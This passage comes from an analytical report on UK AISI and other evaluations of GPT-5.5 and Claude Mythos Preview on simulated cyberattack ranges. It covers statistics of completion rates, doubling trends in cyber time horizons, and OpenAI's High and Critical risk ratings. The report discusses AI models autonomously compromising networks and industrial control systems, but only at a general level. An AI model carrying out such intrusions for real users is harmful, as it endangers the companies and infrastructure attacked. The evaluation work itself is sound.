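It is much less reasonable for an attack on some other network. Suppose that GPT-5.5 could always take over one in five company networks and never the other four. An attacker who picked a network at random would have a 20% chance of success, and trying that network five times wouldn't change this. Trying five different networks would raise the chance of taking over at least one to 67%. AISI made all its attempts on one network, so its result doesn't show how much GPT-5.5's chance of success varies between networks. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can therefore benefit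 more from cheap repeated attempts than one with a particular target.

Repeated attempts on a real network would also affect each other. A second attempt could use passwords and network maps from the first, but a failed first attempt might alert the company. The Last Ones has no defenders who could respond.

### Why GPT-5.5 failed on Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is the 7-step range that ends in an attack on an industrial control system. Cuarto Poder's *GPT-5.5, un nuevo modelo de OpenAI* describes it as a simulation of compromising a power plant. In Cooling Tower, as in many real facilities, an attacker has to get through ordinary information technology (IT), such as office computers and servers, before reaching the *operational technology* (OT) that runs physical machinery.

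GPT-5.5 did not complete the range. The Decoder reports that it got stuck at the IT steps, before reaching the control system. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether GPT-5.5 can attack industrial equipment. AISI had made the same point in April about Mythos Preview, which also got stuck in the IT part of the range.

The number of steps in a simulated attack is a poor measure of its difficulty. GPT-5.5 failed Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, even though it had completed many more IT steps on The Last Ones. If it had the same 95% chance at each step of Cooling Tower, it would complete all seven about 70% of the time. The steps in Cooling Tower must therefore be harder or larger on average, or at least one of them must require something that GPT-5.5 is bad at.

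No AI model had completed the range until mid-May, when the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported no completion by GPT-5.5 in its post about this result.

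## Is GPT-5.5 as capable as Claude Mythos Preview?

AISI's results of 30 April give no good reason to rank either model above the other. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, it reported that a newer version had done better than GPT-5.5 on both ranges. Anthropic's partners were already using the newer version, so GPT-5.5 was probably somewhat less capable than the Mythos Preview they had.

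### The case for parity

On 30 April, each model was slightly ahead on one of AISI's two main tests. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on Expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. Neither completed Cooling Tower.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made almost identical average progress on The Last Ones. In its first April report, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and The Decoder describes a chart from 30 April on which both models are at around 22. These averages use more of the data than the number of completed runs does, because they include progress in unfinished attempts. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the range, but it averaged 16 steps, about six fewer than the other two models. Its best attempt out of ten reached step 28, according to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*,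 an analysis from early May.

The averages also show roughly how far the failed attempts got. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. GPT-5.5's eight failed attempts averaged between 19 and 20. Mythos Preview finished slightly more often, and GPT-5.5 got slightly further when it failed, but one or two different results could have reversed either difference.

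Point Estimate concluded that the two models tied on all of AISI's tests, and noted very wide uncertainty in the comparison of three completions with two.

### Who led on the Expert tasks?

Mythos Preview's score on Expert tasks fell from 73% in AISI's first April report to 68.6% on 30 April, and AISI doesn't explain why in its later posts. A switch to the newer checkpoint probably didn't cause the drop, since AISI found that checkpoint stronger.

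The drop changes which model was ahead, because GPT-5.5's 71.4% is higher than 68.6% but lower than 73%. The 66.7% that OpenAI had published a week earlier was the second-highest pass@1 AISI had recorded, presumably behind Mythos Preview. OpenAI also reported that AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on the narrow tasks, but with a lead within the margin of error.

OpenAI's figures suggest that Mythos Preview solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 but was more reliable on them, if it had the higher pass@1 and the lower pass@5. GPT-5.5's pass@5, probably 19 of 21 tasks, was the highest AISI had recorded. Mythos Preview's score of 68.6% was probably 72 successes. If those came from at most 18 tasks, it succeeded in at least 80% of its attempts at them, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5 on its 19. However, Mythos Preview may have solved only one task fewer than GPT-5.5.

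### Two completions against three

GPT-5.5's success rate on The Last Ones has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%, which overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's interval of about 7% to 65%. If two models each had a 25% chance of success per attempt, their success counts would differ in about 79% of such comparisons, so a gap of one completion would be normal between equally capable models.

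*Fisher's exact test* is a standard way to compare two small counts. Given the total number of successes, it calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both models were equally likely to succeed. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if this probability, the *p-value*, is below 0.05. For two completions against three, the p-value is 1, because five successes can't divide evenly between two models and every possible result therefore has a gap of at least one.

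This doesn't show that the models are equal. The 95% interval for the difference between their success rates runs from a lead of about 26 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to a lead of about 44 points for Mythos Preview. A test with ten attempts per model will miss most differences, even large ones. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 30% and Mythos Preview's were 60%, the difference would be statistically significant in only about 12% of such tests. Because GPT-5.5 completed two attempts, Mythos Preview would have needed to complete eight for the difference to be significant.

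AISI would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, and about 290 per model for rates of 20% and 30%. According to AISI, a full attempt with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 290 attempts would cost about $25,000. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had said Mythos Preview could be five times as expensive as an Opus model, in which case 290 attempts with it would cost about $125,000.

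More attempts at The Last Ones would make the comparison more precise, but it would still apply only to that one network. In July, AISI treated its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results when comparing models, because it has only a few ranges.

### The newer version of Mythos Preview

In mid-May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5 and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5's result on Cooling Tower as 0 of 10.

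| Date and range | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | p-value (Fisher, two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 (earlier checkpoint) | 1.00 |
| Mid-May, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 0.37 |
| Mid-May, Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 0.21 |

Mythos Preview's six completions to GPT-5.5's three are weak evidence that it is more capable, because equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from 26% to 88%, which includes GPT-5.5's 30%. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's improvement on the earlier one, also from three completions to six, is equally weak evidence on its own.

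Mythos Preview's lead doesn't depend entirely on some quirk of The Last Ones, because its newer checkpoint also outperformed GPT-5.5 on Cooling Tower, a different network. The newer checkpoint got past the IT steps that had stopped both GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, then completed the attack on the control system.

GPT-5.5's failures are weaker evidence. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and with zero completions in ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 31%. The table's p-value of 0.21 is not significant either. But the two results point in the same direction, and a test that compares the models separately on each range and then combines the evidence gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

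That calculation assumes that AISI tested GPT-5.5 under similar conditions on both ranges. AISI didn't say in its May post whether GPT-5.5 made new attempts at Cooling Tower or whether its zero completions there date from April. If the third completion of The Last Ones came from a version that refused less often, that version might also have done better on Cooling Tower.

By May, the narrow tasks did little to distinguish the models. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, one more task than GPT-5.5. When both models score close to 100%, even a large difference in ability may barely show in their scores. Epoch AI makes the same point about many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two.

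### Which version did Anthropic's partners have?

By the time AISI published its comparison using the older, weaker checkpoint on 30 April, Anthropic's partners had been using the newer one for about three weeks. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from an "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the organisations in Project Glasswing on 7 April. The Decoder also reports that partners received the checkpoint that completed both ranges.

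Epoch AI, writing in June, thinks this explains much of the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview. People who called the models equal were often right about the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. They could not have known from AISI's April results how the released version would perform.

### Equal tokens or equal money?

AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, which makes sense for measuring what the models can do. Someone paying for the tokens may care more about what each model can do for a given amount of money. According to Point Estimate, GPT-5.5 costs a fourth or a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview.

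Suppose GPT-5.5 succeeds on The Last Ones 30% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 60% of the time, and every attempt uses the same number of tokens. Four attempts with GPT-5.5 would cost as much as one with Mythos Preview and have a 76% chance of at least one success. GPT-5.5 would then be the better choice on this range, despite being less capable.

GPT-5.5's advantage would shrink or disappear if Mythos Preview used fewer tokens. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the newer checkpoint made no further progress after 50 million tokens. If Mythos Preview's attempts cost half as much as the calculation assumes, the same money would buy only two attempts with GPT-5.5, with a 51% chance of at least one success. Cheap attempts wouldn't help on Cooling Tower if GPT-5.5 can't complete that range.

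### How the press described the result

The Decoder wrote in its headline on the April results that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview. In the article, it called the models "on par" and reported that AISI had found GPT-5.5 reached "a similar level" of cyberattack capability. Axios wrote that GPT-5.5 was "nearly as good" as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs.

AISI's more cautious description, "similar", fits the April evidence best because it allows for a moderate difference in either direction, which the tests could not rule out. "Matches" is easy to read as a finding of equality. "Nearly as good" ranks Mythos Preview higher, but the only result that supports this is its three completions against GPT-5.5's two. Axios also reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, but that lead was within the margin of error.

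The Decoder's article mentioned the margin of error, and both outlets gave the numbers of completions, so a careful reader could see how close the results were. Neither could have reported the newer checkpoint's results, because AISI had not yet published them. Anyone who cites these articles to claim that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview is relying on a comparison with the early checkpoint.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5

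By July, both companies had newer models, and OpenAI's was slightly ahead on The Last Ones. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model completed the range in 7 of AISI's 10 attempts. AISI's post of 17 July charts average progress on the range, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes Sol as having the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, with both models close to completing the whole simulation.

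The lead is probably too small to mean much. In a joint assessment with AISI published on 23 July, CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that four released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The two best completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. CAISI doesn't name them, but the 7 matches Sol's result. The 6 could be from Mythos 5 or the newer Mythos Preview. If it is from Mythos 5, the gap is again a single completion. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, so the range had little room left to separate them.

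A modest gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 would also fit Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes the model as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on evaluations of skills such as developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

On the Expert tasks, OpenAI gives Sol a score of 95.0% and GPT-5.5 a score of 85.0%, but lists none for Mythos 5. Setting GPT-5.5's 85.0% beside Mythos Preview's 68.6% from April would be a mistake, because AISI had evidently changed the test. The error bar on Sol's score, ± 9.8 points, fits 20 tasks, of which it solved 19 on every attempt and one never:

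1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 19) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points

The April test probably had 21 tasks. Dropping one that GPT-5.5 had always failed would have raised its score from 71.4% to 75% at most, so the rise to 85.0% must have some further cause, such as different tasks, different test conditions or another version of the model. AISI may have found that Mythos Preview's score rose as well.

### What the results support at each date

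For samples this small, the odds that one model is better are more useful than a verdict on statistical significance. If every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible for each model before the tests, the results of 30 April give a 68% chance that Mythos Preview was more reliable than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, or odds of only about two to one. GPT-5.5 had the slightly higher Expert score. "Similar" was therefore a fair description, provided that readers understood which Mythos Preview it referred to.

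By the same calculation, the mid-May results give a 90% chance that the newer Mythos Preview was more reliable than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones and a 95% chance on Cooling Tower. These percentages apply only to AISI's test conditions and don't measure how the models compare on other networks. Still, from mid-May the evidence favored the view that GPT-5.5 was behind the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had released to its partners.

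In July, the two companies' best models were again too close to rank on The Last Ones. OpenAI had released a model that completed the range about as often as the newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview, roughly three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected a lead of six to 18 months, but its lead on this range was shorter, even measured against that checkpoint.

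## How fast is AI cyberattack capability rising?

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than that trend predicted, but how much better is unclear because both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite. AISI's July estimate suggests even faster growth, but also shows that the measured pace depends on how many tokens the models may use.

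### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

AISI assigns each task in its narrow cyber suite a human completion time, the time a cyber expert would need. It then runs a model on the tasks and records how often the model succeeds. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI fits a curve that gives the chance of success for any task length. The *cyber time horizon* is the length at which that chance is 80%.

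The method comes from METR, which applies it to software tasks, usually with a 50% threshold. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the original version, which fits a logistic curve to success rates against the base-2 logarithm of the time humans take. This S-shaped curve runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same number.

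AISI's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. If each doubling of task length halved those odds (the real figure may differ), the model's results would look like this:

| Time an expert needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
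| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

AISI says the 16-minute figure holds only for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and for tasks similar to those in the suite. It is not the time that Sonnet 4.5 takes, or the time it can work unattended, a misreading that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against for METR's horizons. GPT-5.5, for example, needed about ten minutes for a task that would take an expert 12 hours.

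To measure the pace of progress, AISI plots the horizon of the most capable model at each date against that model's release date and fits an exponential curve. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

### Why AISI caps the test at 2.5 million tokens

The cap is a twentieth of the 50 million tokens that GPT-5.5 could use in AISI's main tests of hard tasks. AISI keeps it low so that it can compare new models with old ones under the same conditions, and so that the models sometimes fail. An 80% horizon exists only if a model's success rate drops below 80% at some task length. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate one.

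The price is that the horizons understate what the models can do, especially on long tasks, which need the most tokens.

On a test with a token cap, a model can lengthen its horizon by solving harder tasks, or by using fewer tokens on tasks that earlier models could solve with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models do both. The two are equally useful to an attacker on a tight budget, but a rising capped horizon doesn't only reflect growing skill.

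### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and 80% success thresholds. It published that estimate a month later in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In February, AISI internally estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It published the newer estimate in May.

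Horizons grow about 2.8-fold in a year if they double every eight months, compared with about 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so these figures only show how much the choice of estimate matters.

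The drop from eight months to 4.7 may partly reflect the period each estimate covers, as well as the new models released over the winter, so progress may not have nearly doubled in speed within three months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months for the period since 2024. AISI doesn't say in the text of its May post when the data behind its November estimate began. If that estimate included more of the slow early years, leaving them out accounts for part of the apparent acceleration.

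GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were well above both of AISI's trend lines. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### What doubles, and what doesn't

The doubling is in task length, not in a model's success rate, which may rise only a little when the horizon doubles. On the curve in the table above, if a model's horizon rose from 16 to 32 minutes, its success rate would rise from 80% to 89% on 16-minute tasks and from 50% to 67% on 64-minute tasks.

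Harm doesn't double on this schedule either, because it depends on how many attackers have access to a model, which systems they attack and how well the owners defend them. A time horizon doesn't measure any of these. Criminals could do more damage with a model that has a one-hour horizon than with one that has a four-hour horizon if many more of them had access to the first.

Ministers blurred this distinction in April. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, sent the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, said AISI had assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. A business leader could easily take this to mean that attacks become twice as effective every four months. The letter's doubling time is also slightly shorter than the 4.7 months AISI published, and implies eightfold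 growth in a year rather than 5.9-fold. The letter may have used an estimate that took Mythos Preview into account, though AISI's May post gives no such figure.

Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

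AISI's cyber tasks may not have the same flat region. If they do, the models that passed through it in 2025 would have made the trend look faster than the underlying improvement. But the flat region would not explain the results of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview well, because those models solved tasks many hours long.

### Why the newest horizons have no firm upper bound

The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 12, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of them even with the cap. AISI therefore had almost no failures on long tasks, and without them it can't tell at what task length a model's success rate drops below 80%.

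Even Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six tasks is limited evidence about its time horizon, because six is a small sample. Suppose a model could reliably solve 80% of the tasks of this length that AISI might have written, and none of the others. It would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six that AISI happened to choose. Mythos Preview's results are therefore compatible with a horizon of around ten hours or of several days.

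How far a horizon extends beyond 12 hours depends on how quickly reliability falls with length, which the suite can't show. Take a model that succeeds at 95% of 12-hour tasks. One simple assumption is that every extra hour of task length carries the same risk of failure, in which case its success rate would reach 80% at about 52 hours. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* describes later analyses that use a more flexible curve, on which the chance of success at length *t* is

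*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

*s* sets the scale. With κ = 1 the risk per hour is constant, and with κ below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that a 2026 analysis by Hamilton put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. With κ = 0.6, the same model's horizon would be about 139 hours, nearly three times as long as with κ = 1, even though both curves pass through 95% at 12 hours.

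The error bars reflect this problem. AISI calculated them with a *bootstrap*, drawing tasks and attempts at random from its results 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon for each draw. In a standard bootstrap, each task is missing from about 37% of the draws. GPT-5.5 failed on only one of the six long tasks, so in more than a third of the draws it would have a perfect record on the remaining long tasks, and the horizon could come out extremely long. The lower end of the error bar is more informative, because the model's failures on shorter tasks help determine it.

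### How firm is the 4.7-month estimate?

AISI made the 4.7-month estimate before it had these near-perfect scores, so the ceiling affects it less, but the estimate has other weaknesses. Just over a third of the human times were measured, including only a few for the six longest tasks. Other experts might also have been faster or slower.

Errors in the human times don't necessarily affect the doubling time. If every time were 50% too long, every horizon would also be 50% too long, and the growth rate would be the same. The trend changes only if the errors vary systematically with task length. For example, if experts overestimate the times for long tasks more than for short ones, so that a tenfold increase in estimated time is actually an eightfold increase, the true doubling time would be about 5.2 months, not 4.7. AISI argues that human times measure difficulty more objectively than the alternatives.

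The trend also depends on a small number of models. To test whether any one model was responsible for it, AISI refitted the curve with each left out in turn. The doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This is good evidence that no single model produced the trend, but the check would not detect a problem that affects all the models, such as an unrepresentative set of tasks.

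METR's results provide a check with different tasks. AISI calculated from them that time horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, at the same 80% threshold. The two analyses cover mostly the same models, so METR's results aren't an independent sample of AI progress, but they make it less likely that AISI's tasks or human completion times produced the fast growth. METR has the same difficulty with the newest models, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving those with a 50% horizon above 16 hours out of the trend.

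Researchers outside AISI have also estimated the pace for cyber tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes measurements from June 2025 on five benchmarks, which gave a doubling time of about five months. Each model had only one try at each task. Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for its own study, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, somewhat longer than AISI's estimate.

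| Estimate | Tasks | Success threshold | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, from METR's results | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

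The studies agree much more closely on growth rates than on horizons. Peters put the horizon of the best models of June 2025 at six minutes. Lyptus Research, according to The Decoder, put that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, at roughly three hours. Together, these figures would imply that horizons doubled about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Differences in tasks and test conditions must account for much of the gap, so one study's growth rate can't be applied to another study's horizon.

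All these trends are averages. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so defenders can't use a doubling time to predict whether the next model will be able to exploit a particular kind of weakness.

### AISI's later estimate: a steeper trend

In early July, AISI re-estimated horizons using two token budgets. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

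These doubling times are much shorter than 4.7 months (about 143 days). The token budget can't fully explain the difference, because the doubling time was only two to three months even with the old cap of 2.5 million tokens. The July trend covers only the latest year of models, so GPT-5.5 and others released since February strongly influence it. That is some evidence that the April results were more than an isolated jump.

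The larger budget makes the trend steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI put the horizon of the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. It concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget and is not a fixed property of AI progress.

The fitted curve crosses 80% at two hours, even though the models solved almost all of the suite's longest tasks, because it also takes account of their failures on shorter ones. AISI had also changed its method. In May it said that horizons were impossible to calculate without the cap, and in July it used a *penalised* fit, which discourages extreme curves when a model has few failures. The 14-hour figure depends partly on that choice and is longer than any task in the suite.

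The new doubling times are best read as describing one unusual year. The Decoder names only five of the models on AISI's chart, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, and a few points over a short period can produce a very steep line. If a horizon of 14 hours kept doubling every 45 days, it would reach about 3,900 hours within a year, which is nearly two years of full-time work for a human expert. AISI doesn't forecast this and has no tasks that could test that figure.

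On 1 December, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. By then, two newer OpenAI models had solved the harder Zero Energy range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* adds that progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts, even though the institute kept raising them during the year. Neither outlet reports a new doubling time, so the July figures are still the latest.

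### Is attack skill a by-product of general progress?

Digital Watch noted that AISI's report on GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that attack skill is a by-product of general progress. This is plausible because attacking and programming require many of the same skills. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading unfamiliar code and working out what it will do with input its author didn't expect, which is also most of what debugging involves. Long attacks, like long software projects, require planning, keeping records and recovering from mistakes. Training a model to program better may therefore also make it better at cyberattacks, even if the company doesn't intend that.

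*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, supports this view. It reports that Mythos Preview's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, and that Anthropic did not train it on security-related tasks. The doubling times for cyber and software tasks are also similar, at 4.7 and 4.2 months, as one would expect if a single underlying ability drove both.

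In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) suspects the opposite: that Mythos Preview made its leap because it was probably the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. CTF tasks suit this method because a program can check each flag automatically. Beren has no inside knowledge of the training. Anthropic does, but outsiders can't check its account. The two explanations may also overlap, because ordinary coding work includes finding and fixing security flaws.

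Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar scores within weeks of each other. This supports AISI's narrower conclusion that the gains aren't limited to one family of models. It is also good evidence that Mythos Preview didn't depend on a discovery only Anthropic had made, which makes it more likely that other developers can reach similar scores.

It does much less to support the by-product explanation. If attack skill comes from general progress, two companies with similarly advanced models should get similar cyber scores. But they should also get similar scores if both trained their models on cyber tasks, because they would be using similar methods on similarly advanced models. Similar scores therefore can't help to choose between the two explanations.

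It is a realistic possibility that several companies trained their models for cyber work in parallel. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that Mythos should not be treated as an isolated breakthrough, noting that OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Several companies clearly wanted AI that was good at security work. But this doesn't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, because a security product can be a general model with fewer restrictions, as GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly is.

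If Mythos Preview's attack skill were purely a by-product of general progress, the model should be about as far above the trend on software tasks as on cyber tasks. It was far above the trend on AISI's own cyber tasks, but AISI calculated that including it shortens the doubling time on METR's software tasks only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This hints at some extra gain specific to cyber, but the evidence is weak because a single model can't change a trend line very much, and METR's tasks may be too short to show how capable Mythos Preview is.

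Developers could settle whether general training or cyber training produces most of a model's attack skill by training two copies, one with cyber tasks and one without, and comparing their scores. If general training produces most of it, leaving out cyber tasks would slow the growth only slightly, and attack capability would keep rising for as long as coding and reasoning improve. If cyber training produces most of it, companies have more control over the pace. The jump in April might then also have been partly a one-off gain from the first serious attempt at cyber training, with smaller gains to follow. The continued progress through December is some evidence against a one-off gain, but companies may have kept adding cyber training.

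## Do other tests of GPT-5.5 agree?

Like AISI's tests, other tests showed that GPT-5.5 was clearly better than GPT-5.4 and could complete long attacks, though not reliably. The results differ more on how it compares with Mythos Preview. In two academic benchmarks, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known software flaws into working attacks, whereas AISI's April results showed little difference between the two models.

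### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI tests its models partly to rate them under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks.

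OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Completing The Last Ones is not enough for a Critical rating, because its network has no active defences.

OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High, so the open question in April was whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical.

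### One success in 16 trials

OpenAI has its own cyber ranges, a set of 15 scenarios in simulated networks. In one, the agent exploits a web application, steals credentials and changes access policies to reach other machines. OpenAI runs each scenario 16 times and counts it as passed if at least one trial succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12.

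This rule gives much higher figures than AISI's count of completed attempts, because a single success outweighs 15 failures:

| Chance of success in each trial | Chance of passing the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |

In AISI's results of 30 April, GPT-5.5 completed a range in 2 of its 20 attempts across two ranges, or 10%. OpenAI's rule would give it a score of 50% for the same results, because it completed one of the two ranges at least once. GPT-5.5's 14 passes on OpenAI's scenarios could have come from as few as 14 successes in 240 trials, so its average success rate there could have been anywhere from 6% to 93%.

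The 20-point improvement over GPT-5.4 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from three scenarios. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were equally capable, three differences would all favour the same model a quarter of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex had also already passed one of the three scenarios, in which the agent has to get around a firewall. OpenAI attributes the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence.

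Two other OpenAI tests add little. GPT-5.5 did so well on professional-level CTF challenges that they no longer show its limits. OpenAI scored these by pass@12, another generous rule. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real web applications. OpenAI used 34 of them, withheld the source code, and scored by pass@1 to measure consistency. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than earlier models.

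### Vulnerability research on hardened software

VulnLMP was the most decisive test for the rating. In it, a model looks for new flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. The model has the source code and a system that can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel. It decides where to look and builds its own tools. OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead until its checking software confirms a reproducible demonstration of the security impact.

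GPT-5.5 kept up research campaigns for several days, sometimes with supervision and redirection. It found credible memory flaws, and in some cases gained a controlled way to read memory, alter it or redirect the program. But it never produced a working full exploit chain, the sequence of exploits that an attacker needs to take over a target. OpenAI concluded that the main bottleneck was GPT-5.5's poor judgement in deciding which leads to pursue further and in turning crashes into something an attacker could control.

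OpenAI therefore rated GPT-5.5 High but not Critical. GPT-5.5 automated much of the work of finding flaws, which is strong evidence for High. The evidence against Critical is weaker, because a different agent or a larger budget might have produced a full exploit.

Later tests by Irregular, the security firm that helped build some of AISI's tasks, show that GPT-5.5 could find serious flaws in software people currently use. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities found in Irregular's evaluation of the newer model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, the same as GPT-5.5, rather than Critical because the newer model could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, Axios reported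 in August that OpenAI had delayed its next-generation model, Astra, after it reached Critical.

### Irregular's short and long challenges

Before GPT-5.5's release, Irregular tested it on two sets of challenges. On the first, which measures individual skills, GPT-5.5's success rate averaged 98% on network attack simulation, 92% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 54% on evasion. It solved every challenge at least once. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the network challenges cover standard attack sequences, network mapping, and equipment such as firewalls and file servers.

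These results agree with AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 could do most narrow tasks. GPT-5.5 scored much lower on evasion, which AISI's CTF tasks largely leave out. Irregular considered weak operational security (poor concealment of the attack and the attacker) one of the obstacles to using GPT-5.5's skills in the real world.

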